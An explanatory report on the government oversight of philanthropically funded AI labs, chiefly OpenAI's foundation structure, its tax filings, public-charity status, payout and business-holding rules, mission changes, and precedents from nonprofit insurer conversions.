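# Government oversight of AI labs founded or funded by philanthropy

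## What philanthropically funded AI labs are and whom they answer to

A philanthropically funded AI lab is an AI research organisation that started with charitable gifts, that a charity or trust controls, or that depends on a few private donors. The best known is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit research group, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company that sells its products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company in which an independent trust appoints directors. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has relied mostly on money from its founder, the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

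A company's directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them, and more loosely to customers, who can buy elsewhere. A public agency answers to elected officials and through them to voters. A charity has no voters and no shareholders who could sue, and its board typically chooses its own successors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) calls this a potentially severe accountability problem. The main check from outside the board is a state official. That may be enough for a museum, whose mistakes mostly affect the museum itself, but an AI lab's decisions can affect people who have never heard of the charity behind it.

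### The basic terms

US law lets a charity earn a great deal of money, as long as the surplus goes back into a purpose that benefits the public and no private person takes the profit. That purpose, as stated in the founding documents, is the charity's **mission**, and the directors are legally bound to serve it. OpenAI described its mission in a 2016 application for tax exemption to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, the new lab wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and had no plans to develop commercial products. Those plans later changed completely. OpenAI says its mission has stayed constant and only its way of pursuing it has changed. A nonprofit lawyer consulted by the Associated Press saw nothing wrong with a structure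 that developed later, as long as the nonprofit reported it on its annual tax returns.

**Fiduciary duty** is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Directors of an ordinary company owe that loyalty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's mission and so may have to refuse a deal that would make the organisation richer.

A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The board decides how much weight each gets, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed out in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can use the public as a "mere pretext" for profit, and that little in the legal form would stop it. Directors of OpenAI's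 company, OpenAI Group PBC, may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, a restriction that the PBC form itself does not impose. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) ranks this as the most important concession that state officials won from the company.

Those officials were **state attorneys general**, the chief law officers of US states, who supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. Because a charity has no owners, the attorney general in effect represents the public. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans and had secured concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose".

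### Three kinds of organisation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI through special voting rights. It held only 26% of the company's shares when the current structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints every member of the company's board and can replace directors at any time. The Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop a model's release, is also a committee of the Foundation's board. The Foundation answers for its use of these powers to its own directors and to the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

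Legal control has proved weaker in practice than the formal structure suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft immediately offered him a job, many of the top researchers would probably have followed him there, and within about a week he was back in charge of OpenAI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein take the episode as evidence of both the promise and the limits of the structure. The board had the right to fire him, but the staff and investors could make its decision unworkable.

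Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute with about 200 staff, in 2014. It owns no large company and has no outside investors, so its board and its main funder have the most power over it. The two overlap, as Ai2 lists Jody Allen, the trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, as a board member. The main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows Paul Allen's instructions. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the fund prefers applied AI to costly work on the largest models and is replacing annual support with funding for individual proposals. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 and joined Microsoft with several leading researchers. The funder's change in priorities had helped redirect the institute, and nobody outside the two organisations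 had a say in it.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds other groups and trains no models itself. According to Observer, it originated with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who keep their charitable wealth in a foundation, Good Ventures, with about $10 billion in assets. Coefficient researches and recommends the foundation's grants. It began funding AI safety in 2015, and in July 2026 it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, counts 119 Coefficient staff who work on grants, 43 of them on AI-focused teams. Such a funder answers to its donors and board, and the groups it funds answer to it, at least to the extent that they need the next grant.

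### Three bodies of law

Charity law governs whether directors serve the mission and whether charitable property stays in charitable use. Company law governs who appoints the directors, what shareholders receive and when they may sue. AI safety law, by far the newest of the three, addresses harm by placing duties on frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models. Several statutes identify these developers by computing power and revenue.

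An accountability gap exists when no outside body has both the right and the means to examine and correct a decision of public importance. For example, suppose a lab controlled by a charity halves the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. An attorney general may ask whether the board still serves the mission, but judging the answer takes technical knowledge, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suspect that the usual gap in expertise between regulators and industry is even wider in AI than elsewhere. Shareholders have little reason to object, since the cut saves money. A safety regulator can step in if the cut breaches a specific statutory duty, but may otherwise have to wait for an accident.

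### From gifts to investment

Little of this seemed urgent when the labs began, because AI research was cheap. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), researchers trained the models for celebrated papers on a laptop, and a gift of a few million dollars could fund a lot of work. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. By 2017 a group of donors had put $26 million into an initiative on AI ethics at MIT and Harvard.

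OpenAI's founders announced a commitment of $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI (2024). The company published those numbers in response to a lawsuit by Musk, so its account of what each side wanted deserves some caution, though the total is close to the Chronicle's.

Company funding over the past two years has been on a much larger scale. The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) contains the national totals, and *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) lists the largest single funding rounds.

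| Period | What the money was | Sum | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years from 2015 | Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | about $137 million | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Stephen Schwarzman's gift to MIT for a college of computing | $350 million | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| 2013–2024 | All US federal contracts and grants for AI | $20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and the growth of the field | $351 million | Manifund |
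| 2025 | US private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| First quarter of 2026 | One OpenAI funding round | $120 billion | James |
| Second quarter of 2026 | One Anthropic funding round | $65 billion | James |

OpenAI's round came to almost 900 times what donors gave its nonprofit in those first four years. For every dollar that Coefficient committed in 2025, private investors put about $800 into American AI. Newer coalitions do not narrow the gap much. Klein (2026), in *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)*, a post on a grant-search company's blog, reports that ten foundations launched a joint programme, Humanity AI, worth $500 million over five years. The comparison is a little unfair, since grants for safety research and investments in data centres buy different things, but the funding gap does explain who can afford to train the largest models. Stanford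 HAI found that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models.

Nonprofit labs fell behind mainly because they cannot sell shares. Investors pay for data centres in return for part of the profit, which a charity may not give them. OpenAI's leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and in 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion in total by 2024. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in that article that tax forms capture OpenAI's activities poorly.

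Organisations that stayed nonprofit describe similar difficulties, though they have no change of structure to defend. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board has to ask whether charitable money is best spent on trying to keep pace. The National Science Foundation and the chip-maker Nvidia are supporting an Ai2 project with $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year.

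Nonprofit labs also struggle to keep staff. In 2015 a charitable mission could make up for a lower salary. Nine of the ten researchers whom OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman approached took the job at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid. By 2025 the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, with a budget under $3 million, was losing people to companies that tripled or quadrupled their pay. Its head, Stella Biderman, told the Chronicle that she had declined a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its charitable status. Foundations now ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

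The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion at the end, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is shares, or rights to shares, in the company it controls. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year, though tax law does not require it to give away a minimum amount.

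### The argument over private philanthropic power

The Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich makes the general case against large private giving in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that a big gift is an exercise of power because it turns private wealth into decisions about public matters. A firm that serves people badly loses customers and a politician who does so can lose an election, but a foundation that does so carries on. The public also pays for part of the gift, since donors get tax relief on it, yet the donors alone decide where the money goes. Other citizens thus subsidize the extra influence that rich people gain over public matters.

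Critics make the same argument about the OpenAI Foundation. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition of nonprofits, asked whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". At the time, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

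Defenders of philanthropic funding first argue that it pays for work nobody else funds. Tuna argues that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable incentives to make its deployment safe. Coefficient was paying for AI safety research seven years before ChatGPT made the subject popular, which supports her argument. Mike Kubzansky, who runs eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic venture, wants donors to fund the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, such as tools for auditing models, and thinks this takes far less money than building the models. Biderman adds that the public needs experts who understand the technology and have no financial stake in its success.

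The second argument for philanthropic funding is its independence from government. A state that sees AI as a military asset may not want to hear about the dangers, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors of all. A donor who needs no votes can support unwelcome research for decades. Reich accepts much of this argument. In *Just Giving* he defends foundations as a source of slow, risky social experiments that companies and elected governments avoid, and that foundations can run because they do not answer to customers or voters. A narrower criticism is that Coefficient's style of giving neglects American democratic institutions. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that it does fund domestic work but does not fund more because others already serve the area comparatively well.

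The defence seems stronger for grants than for the control of a lab. A bad grant wastes some money, and another donor can fund the opposite view. That assumes a variety of donors, however, and much of AI safety research depends on one couple's fortune. A board that controls a frontier lab decides for everyone its models affect, and no rival board can undo a release. The OpenAI Foundation also grows richer as the company does. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this as a merit in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), arguing that the company's success will pay for the charity's work. Aguilar sees it as the problem with the whole arrangement, because essentially the same people have to serve a charitable mission and maximise profit.

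In Denmark, charitable foundations often own large companies, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with less risk and more stability. Fewer studies have examined their social effects, but the findings also tend to be favorable. Critics of OpenAI say the best-known example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year, and that OpenAI has neither. However, none of the Danish companies faced the race for capital that AI labs face. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let regulators appoint one or a few directors to AI companies' boards. Their greatest worry about unusual structures like OpenAI's is that regulators will trust them and supervise less.

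## Finding out which rules apply to a lab and its funder

An AI lab usually consists of more than one legal organisation. OpenAI has at least two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and different people supervise them under different laws. Someone who suspects that the lab has broken a rule has to work out which organisation acted before asking whether the act was lawful. Free public records contain most of the information needed to do this.

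### Tracing the organisations behind a lab

The best place to start is the charity's annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Form 990. Its Schedule R lists every related organisation, with its legal home and the body that directly controls it. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2021, for example, lists OpenAI GP LLC, the company through which the nonprofit then ran its business arm, and names the nonprofit as its controller. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the returns for 2016 to 2024. A lab with no charity at the top files no such return, so the search has to begin in the states' company registers.

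The form an organization files also shows its tax class. Public charities file the ordinary Form 990 and may keep their donors' names out of the public copy. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists their investments and large donors.

The state of incorporation comes next, because its law sets the directors' duties. NYU Law's *Grunin Tepper Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's conversion into a Delaware public benefit corporation, so Delaware's benefit-company statute applies even though the staff work in California. The state where a charity keeps its assets also matters, because that state's attorney general can protect them. Charities that operate in California must register there every year. OpenAI filed its renewal with the state's Registry of Charitable Trusts alongside its 2020 federal return. A charity that fails to renew risks a minimum tax of $800, plus interest and penalties,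 which is unlikely to deter a large charity.

The last step is to record who supervises each organisation and what it must publish, and only then to add any special promises it has made. Not For Private Gain (2025) followed this order when OpenAI announced a revised plan in May 2025. Because the company had disclosed few details, the campaign assessed the plan under Delaware's default rules and gave no credit for commitments OpenAI had not made publicly.

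Five legal forms come up repeatedly among AI labs and their funders. The least familiar is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on where to send the money.

| Legal form | Supervisor | Public filings | Payout duty | Limit on owning a business | Deals with insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
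| Public charity | IRS and state attorney general | Form 990, with grants and top salaries | None for most | None for most | Lawful at a fair price; tax on any excess (section 4958) |
| Private foundation | IRS and state attorney general | Form 990-PF, with grants, investments and large donors | About 5% of investment assets a year (section 4942) | 20% of voting stock, less insiders' holdings (section 4943) | Mostly banned, even at a fair price (section 4941) |
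| Philanthropic LLC | No charity regulator | Nothing about its gifts | None | None | Ordinary company and tax law only |
| Donor-advised fund | IRS and attorney general, through the host charity | The host's Form 990, which does not link grants to donors | None | Same as a private foundation | No grants, loans or pay from the fund to its donor |
| Public benefit corporation | Its shareholders | In Delaware, a statement to shareholders every two years | None | None | Company law on directors' conflicts |

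Two labs with similar products can thus face very different scrutiny. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the trust that appoints directors to its board is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises either of them as a charity. According to ProMarket, a typical Delaware public benefit corporation answers only to its own board on whether it serves the public good. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and when Lawfare discussed OpenAI's plans, no public benefit corporation had ever been held accountable for neglecting it. Donors can choose their legal structure too. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan run their philanthropy through an LLC, which also lets them keep control of it.

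### The private foundation rules, step by step

Congress wrote most of the rules for private foundations in 1969, when it suspected that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while charities received little. The rules are in sections 4940 to 4946 of the Internal Revenue Code and penalize violations with special taxes.

The first step is to check whether a charity is classified as a private foundation or a public charity. Under section 509(a), every charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies as one of several types of public charity. The accounting firm EY (2024) described two organisations that the IRS examined and reclassified as private foundations. Both kept their tax exemption, so reclassification does not close a charity down.

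A private foundation then has to identify its insiders, whom section 4946 calls disqualified persons. They include directors, officers, large donors, the families of these people, and companies in which they together hold more than 35% of the votes.

Section 4941 forbids most dealings between the foundation and its insiders. A director may not sell the foundation a building, even below the market price. The foundation may pay an insider reasonable wages for professional work, and insiders may give it goods and services for free. The insider owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year the deal remains in place, and 200% if nobody undoes it. Public charities fall under the milder section 4958, which allows the same sale at a fair price and taxes the insider only on any amount above that price.

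Section 4942 requires the foundation to spend roughly 5% of the value of its assets each year, not counting assets it uses directly for its charitable work. It has until the end of the following year to do so. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the charitable programme both count. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and the rate rises to 100% if it still does not distribute the money.

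Section 4943 limits a foundation's business holdings, and an IRS page archived by Longterm Wiki gives the main numbers. A foundation may generally hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. If the insiders have 5%, the foundation may keep 15%. The combined limit rises to 35% when unrelated outsiders effectively control the company, and a holding of 2% or less is always allowed. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift normally has five years to dispose of the surplus. After that it owes 10% of the surplus's value each year, and 200% if it still does not dispose of it.

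Smaller rules add a 1.39% tax on investment income and penalties for reckless investments and for lobbying. The lobbying rule would affect OpenAI, since its nonprofit answered yes on its 2024 return to a question about whether it had lobbied or had chosen the special spending cap for charities that lobby.

### Why the OpenAI Foundation counts as a public charity

None of the strict rules applies to the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had thought a public charity the most effective vehicle for the mission. The founders' intentions don't determine its tax class, though, and the charity has to pass a test every year. The calculation is in Schedule A of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the Form 990 for 2024.

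A charity passes the public support test if at least one third of its total support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2% of total support, while money from governments and other publicly supported charities counts in full. Interest and dividends count toward total support but not public support.

| Year | Gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit | Interest and similar income |
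|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

Gifts made up about $7.7 million of the nonprofit's $8.9 million in total support, or 86.75%, far above the threshold. The nonprofit deducted nothing for gifts above the cap of 2% of total support, which was about $177,000. The large sums it received in 2020 and 2023 therefore probably came from other public charities, which may include hosts of donor-advised funds, or from many donors who each gave less than the cap.

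The test measures income and ignores wealth, so a charity with a stake worth $140 billion can pass because of $7.7 million in gifts. But it will keep passing only if OpenAI's company continues to pay almost no dividends. On the 2024 figures, about $14 million of extra dividends over the five years, or 0.01% of the stake's value, would have pushed the public share below one third. Below that level, a charity can still argue that it qualifies based on its circumstances, as long as the share stays above 10%. Selling shares doesn't lower the public share, because the calculation excludes gains from sales. The 2023 gifts will drop out of the five-year window with the 2028 return, so the Foundation will need new gifts by then.

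*Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper by Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains why OpenAI's nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after its October 2025 restructuring. Some commentators thought the restructuring had turned it into a private foundation. The published calculations support Aprill's conclusion, at least up to 2024.

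The same test is harder for a research institute with one rich founder. Nearly all of the founder's giving is above the 2% cap and doesn't count, so an organisation like the Allen Institute for AI has to find support elsewhere or qualify in another way. Federal research grants help because they count in full. An institute that fails the test can still become a private operating foundation, which spends its money on its own research and follows a different spending rule.

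### What a 5% payout would come to

The Foundation's 2025 tax return, as reported by The New York Times and quoted on Slashdot, lists $167 billion in assets, made up of about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out 5%, or $8.35 billion. The Foundation gave $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion, which is 0.6% of those assets and about an eighth of what a private foundation would have to pay out.

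A fair assessment of the difference critics have emphasized has to account for timing. The Foundation received its present stake only on October 28, 2025, and under the tax rules, a foundation counts an asset only for the part of the year it held the asset. The 5% duty for the last 65 days of 2025 would have been about $1.5 billion, and the Foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay it.

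The shares have no public market, and the rights to further shares cannot yet fund anything. OpenAI describes these rights as a warrant that would give its holder significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Tax law makes only a small allowance for assets that are hard to sell, letting a foundation mark down a large block of shares by no more than 10%.

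| How the assets count | Value | 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the 2025 return | $167 billion | $8.35 billion |
| The same, marked down by 10% | $150.3 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Equity only, without the rights | $140.2 billion | about $7 billion |
| Everything, but only for the 65 days of 2025 | $167 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Estimated value in September 2026 | about $200 billion | about $10 billion |

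The last estimate comes from Not For Private Gain (2026). The estimates vary widely, but apart from the short first year, all of them are at least seven times the pledge.

The Foundation's lawyers would have a much stronger argument if they claimed that controlling OpenAI is how the charity pursues its mission. The 5% calculation leaves out assets that a foundation uses directly for its charitable purpose and investments it makes mainly to further that purpose, so they could argue that it should leave out almost the whole stake. Taylor did write that the business would itself advance the mission. But the IRS would have good grounds to refuse the claim, because an investment qualifies only if earning money is not a significant reason for it, and Taylor has also promoted the stake as the source of the charity's future wealth.

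The OpenAI Foundation has sped up its grantmaking since the spring. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that. It has also committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the effects of AI but, according to WTOP News, set no date for spending the money.

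### Testing the 26% stake against the business limit

The Foundation's 26% stake is six percentage points over the basic 20% limit. At the end of 2025 that excess was worth about $32 billion, and the first annual tax on it would be about $3.2 billion. Any voting shares held by directors or large donors would lower the limit and increase the tax.

This simple test understates the Foundation's surplus, however. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. Only the Foundation has that power, through a special class of shares called Class N, according to Not For Private Gain. Measured that way, it holds all the votes, and its surplus is 80 percentage points. It could not use the 35% ceiling either, because that applies only when outsiders control the company.

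An exception from 2018 lets a foundation own a whole business if the company gives all its net operating profit to charity and most of the foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI would fail both conditions, because outside investors have a claim on its company's profits and the company's board overlaps almost completely with the foundation's.

If the IRS did reclassify the Foundation, the business limit would harm it far more than the payout rule. The Foundation would have to give up its power to choose the company's directors, or persuade the IRS that the company is part of its charitable programme and does not count as a business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the Foundation keep that power when they negotiated the restructuring.

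Charities rarely control large companies in the United States, but HistPhil (2025), a blog on the history of philanthropy, cites the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania as a precedent. The trust has assets of around $23 billion and controls the Hershey chocolate company for the benefit of a school. Tax law treats schools as public charities however rich they are.

### What the filings reveal and what they miss

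Form 990 is useful for small, concrete details. OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024 and spent $14,076 on pay, while it legally controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) cites two grants from the nonprofit's list, $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. Together they made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away that year.

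The same return listed the nonprofit's total assets as $14.7 million, although investors had valued its subsidiary at $157 billion in October 2024. From the balance sheet alone, the nonprofit would have looked like a modest grant-maker. It also reported that no independent accountant had audited its financial statements, either alone or combined with its subsidiaries'. An accountant had only compiled or reviewed them, which involves much less checking.

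Returns also arrive late. Altman signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, almost eleven months after the year ended and three weeks after the restructuring. Charities may take this long if they request an extension. The 2025 return became public news only in December 2026. On that return, the charity should have stated whether it disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets during the year, so the return is the first place to look for information about the restructuring.

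The change in the mission statement is the best-known discovery from these forms. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed it while reading the 2024 return and wrote about it in The Conversation. The wording had already changed at least once before:

| Source | Mission as OpenAI worded it | "Safely" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 application to the IRS | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | No |
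| Return for 2020 | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity | No |
| Returns for 2022 and 2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| Return for 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity | No |

All the versions before 2024 also kept the 2016 phrase about being "unconstrained" by financial return. It appears in the statement for 2020 in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021) and in the statement for 2023 in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), and it disappeared together with "safely". Ebrahim takes the two deletions as an explicit sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He argues that it will be hard to hold the two organisations' boards accountable for safety, since neither mission mentions it any more. He also notes that the California memorandum does not indicate whether the attorney general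 knew of the change.

The evidence for a deliberate retreat is weaker than it first appears. A line on a tax form does not change the mission in the founding documents. Seven months before Altman signed the 2024 return, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quoted the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which was already about ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. OpenAI may simply have changed the form to match the articles. The longer description of its work in the same return still includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity" and describes the Safety and Security Committee.

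This explanation doesn't resolve Ebrahim's legal worry, which is about what the articles leave out. An attorney general who wanted to enforce safety through the mission would have to argue that unsafe AI cannot benefit all of humanity. A court might well accept that, but the argument would be easier if the mission in the articles mentioned safety. Losing the phrase about financial return may matter more, because nothing in the articles' purpose obviously replaces it. The new wording also depends on the meaning of AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company has considerable say over when its own systems meet that definition.

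### How many people check

Very few officials read these filings. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute found about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices nationwide, and almost a third of the offices had less than one full-time position. These staff handle hospitals, universities and fundraising fraud as well as AI labs. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2014 that the IRS had examined 0.7% of tax-exempt organisations in the previous year. Both figures are old, and the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

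Aprill and Loui, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warned that the "depleted budgets of state and federal regulators" would make it hard for regulators to weigh in effectively. They thought protecting the charity's interests against such strong profit incentives would be a heroic task.

California and Delaware managed a long investigation of OpenAI, so a large state can find the people for one famous case. The agreements that ended it let the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, according to Not For Private Gain. This is a sensible answer to the shortage because it gives the office technical knowledge without a new budget, but it depends on an agreement with one lab. An attorney general investigating a smaller AI charity would have to pay for the experts or do without them.

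### Whether payout rules should reach charities like this one

None of the restructuring commitments listed by Not For Private Gain sets a minimum payout. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. *USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the larger pledge is far too little. Not For Private Gain adds that delay makes little sense for a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon, since grants to prepare society for it lose value once it arrives.

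Congress could close the gap by changing the law, as it has already done in part. Some public charities that exist to support other charities must pay out a minimum amount, and some of them also face the limit on business holdings. The least closely supervised type must generally pay out 3.5% of its assets a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out about $5.8 billion. Lawmakers have a more immediate reason to look at the subject, as the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give away large amounts of stock. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, several members of Congress are concerned about the tax revenue that such gifts would cost, and their concern adds to a wider debate on overseeing tax-exempt organisations.

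The objection that a charity cannot spend shares it cannot sell seems weak for OpenAI, since a full 5% payout would equal only about 7% of the company's $120 billion funding round in early 2026. The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities, and tax law would count them at market value. A better objection is that if the company keeps growing, any shares the Foundation sells now would have been worth more later. If AI valuations collapse, though, the Foundation would be better off having sold early, and the Eyes on OpenAI coalition already wants it to diversify for that reason.

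Losing control of the company would be the most serious harm, but a payout rule need not cause it. The Foundation appoints directors through its Class N shares, which it could keep while selling a good part of its ordinary shares. The danger comes from the business limit, which reclassification would impose along with the payout duty. A narrow statute would avoid the problem if it required a payout from public charities with very large stakes in one company but did not change their voting rights. It should also make clear that paying staff to oversee the company's safety work counts as charitable spending. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed any such staff.

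Even a well-drafted payout rule measures only how much a charity spends. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The campaign Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships with company money, and it worries that the Foundation is covering costs that OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid. The Foundation's grant would probably count in full under a 5% rule.

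## Protecting charitable assets when a lab changes its structure

Payout rules govern how a charity uses its wealth each year, but a restructuring can take that wealth out of the charity. The state attorney general is usually the official best placed to prevent this. Charities may merge or shrink but can never become businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). A so-called conversion is a sale in which a company buys the charity's assets at fair market value. The money must then stay in the charitable sector, as Fortune (2024) explains.

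The regulator first lists what the charity owns, which for an AI lab includes research, software, shares in subsidiaries and the right to run the business. It then values these assets, including control, since buyers normally pay more for the power to run a company than for a passive share of its profits. The regulator also has to find out who negotiated for the charity. A fair price should come from bargaining between independent parties, which cannot happen if the same people are on both sides. The regulator can then let the deal proceed, go to court to block it, or use the threat of court to get better terms.

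A fair price for a charity's assets is not always enough. Under a common-law doctrine called cy pres, a charity that changes its function must still use its assets for a purpose close to the original one, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. ProMarket adds that the charity needs a court's permission to change its overall purpose, and that the attorney general must be a party to the case.

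### The precedent from hospitals and insurers

States seldom intervene in a company's legal structure, and when Delaware does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Conversions of health insurers involved the largest sums. Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in the 1930s as charities that insured anyone, regardless of health, in return for tax breaks. In 1994 their national association began letting for-profit companies own them, and many plans were sold or became for-profit.

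In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its private insurance business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Regulators at first approved the transfer without requiring anything for charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). When they reconsidered, the insurer argued that it owed nothing because it had not fully converted. It then offered about $100 million, spread over 20 years. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused, and his department hired independent consultants to value the company. In September 1995 the two sides settled on $3.2 billion.

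The money went to two new foundations. Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK* (1995) describes one that would make health grants and start with $1.2 billion in stock, and another that would hold $2 billion in stock and gradually sell it. Eleven of the grant-making foundation's 20 directors were to be new, and nine were to come from Blue Cross. Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reports that, in the final version, regulators made Blue Cross dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. This did not hurt WellPoint much, since its share price later tripled. Governing attributes part of Mendoza's success to the company's blunders, such as insulting a powerful legislator, so a better-behaved company might have paid less.

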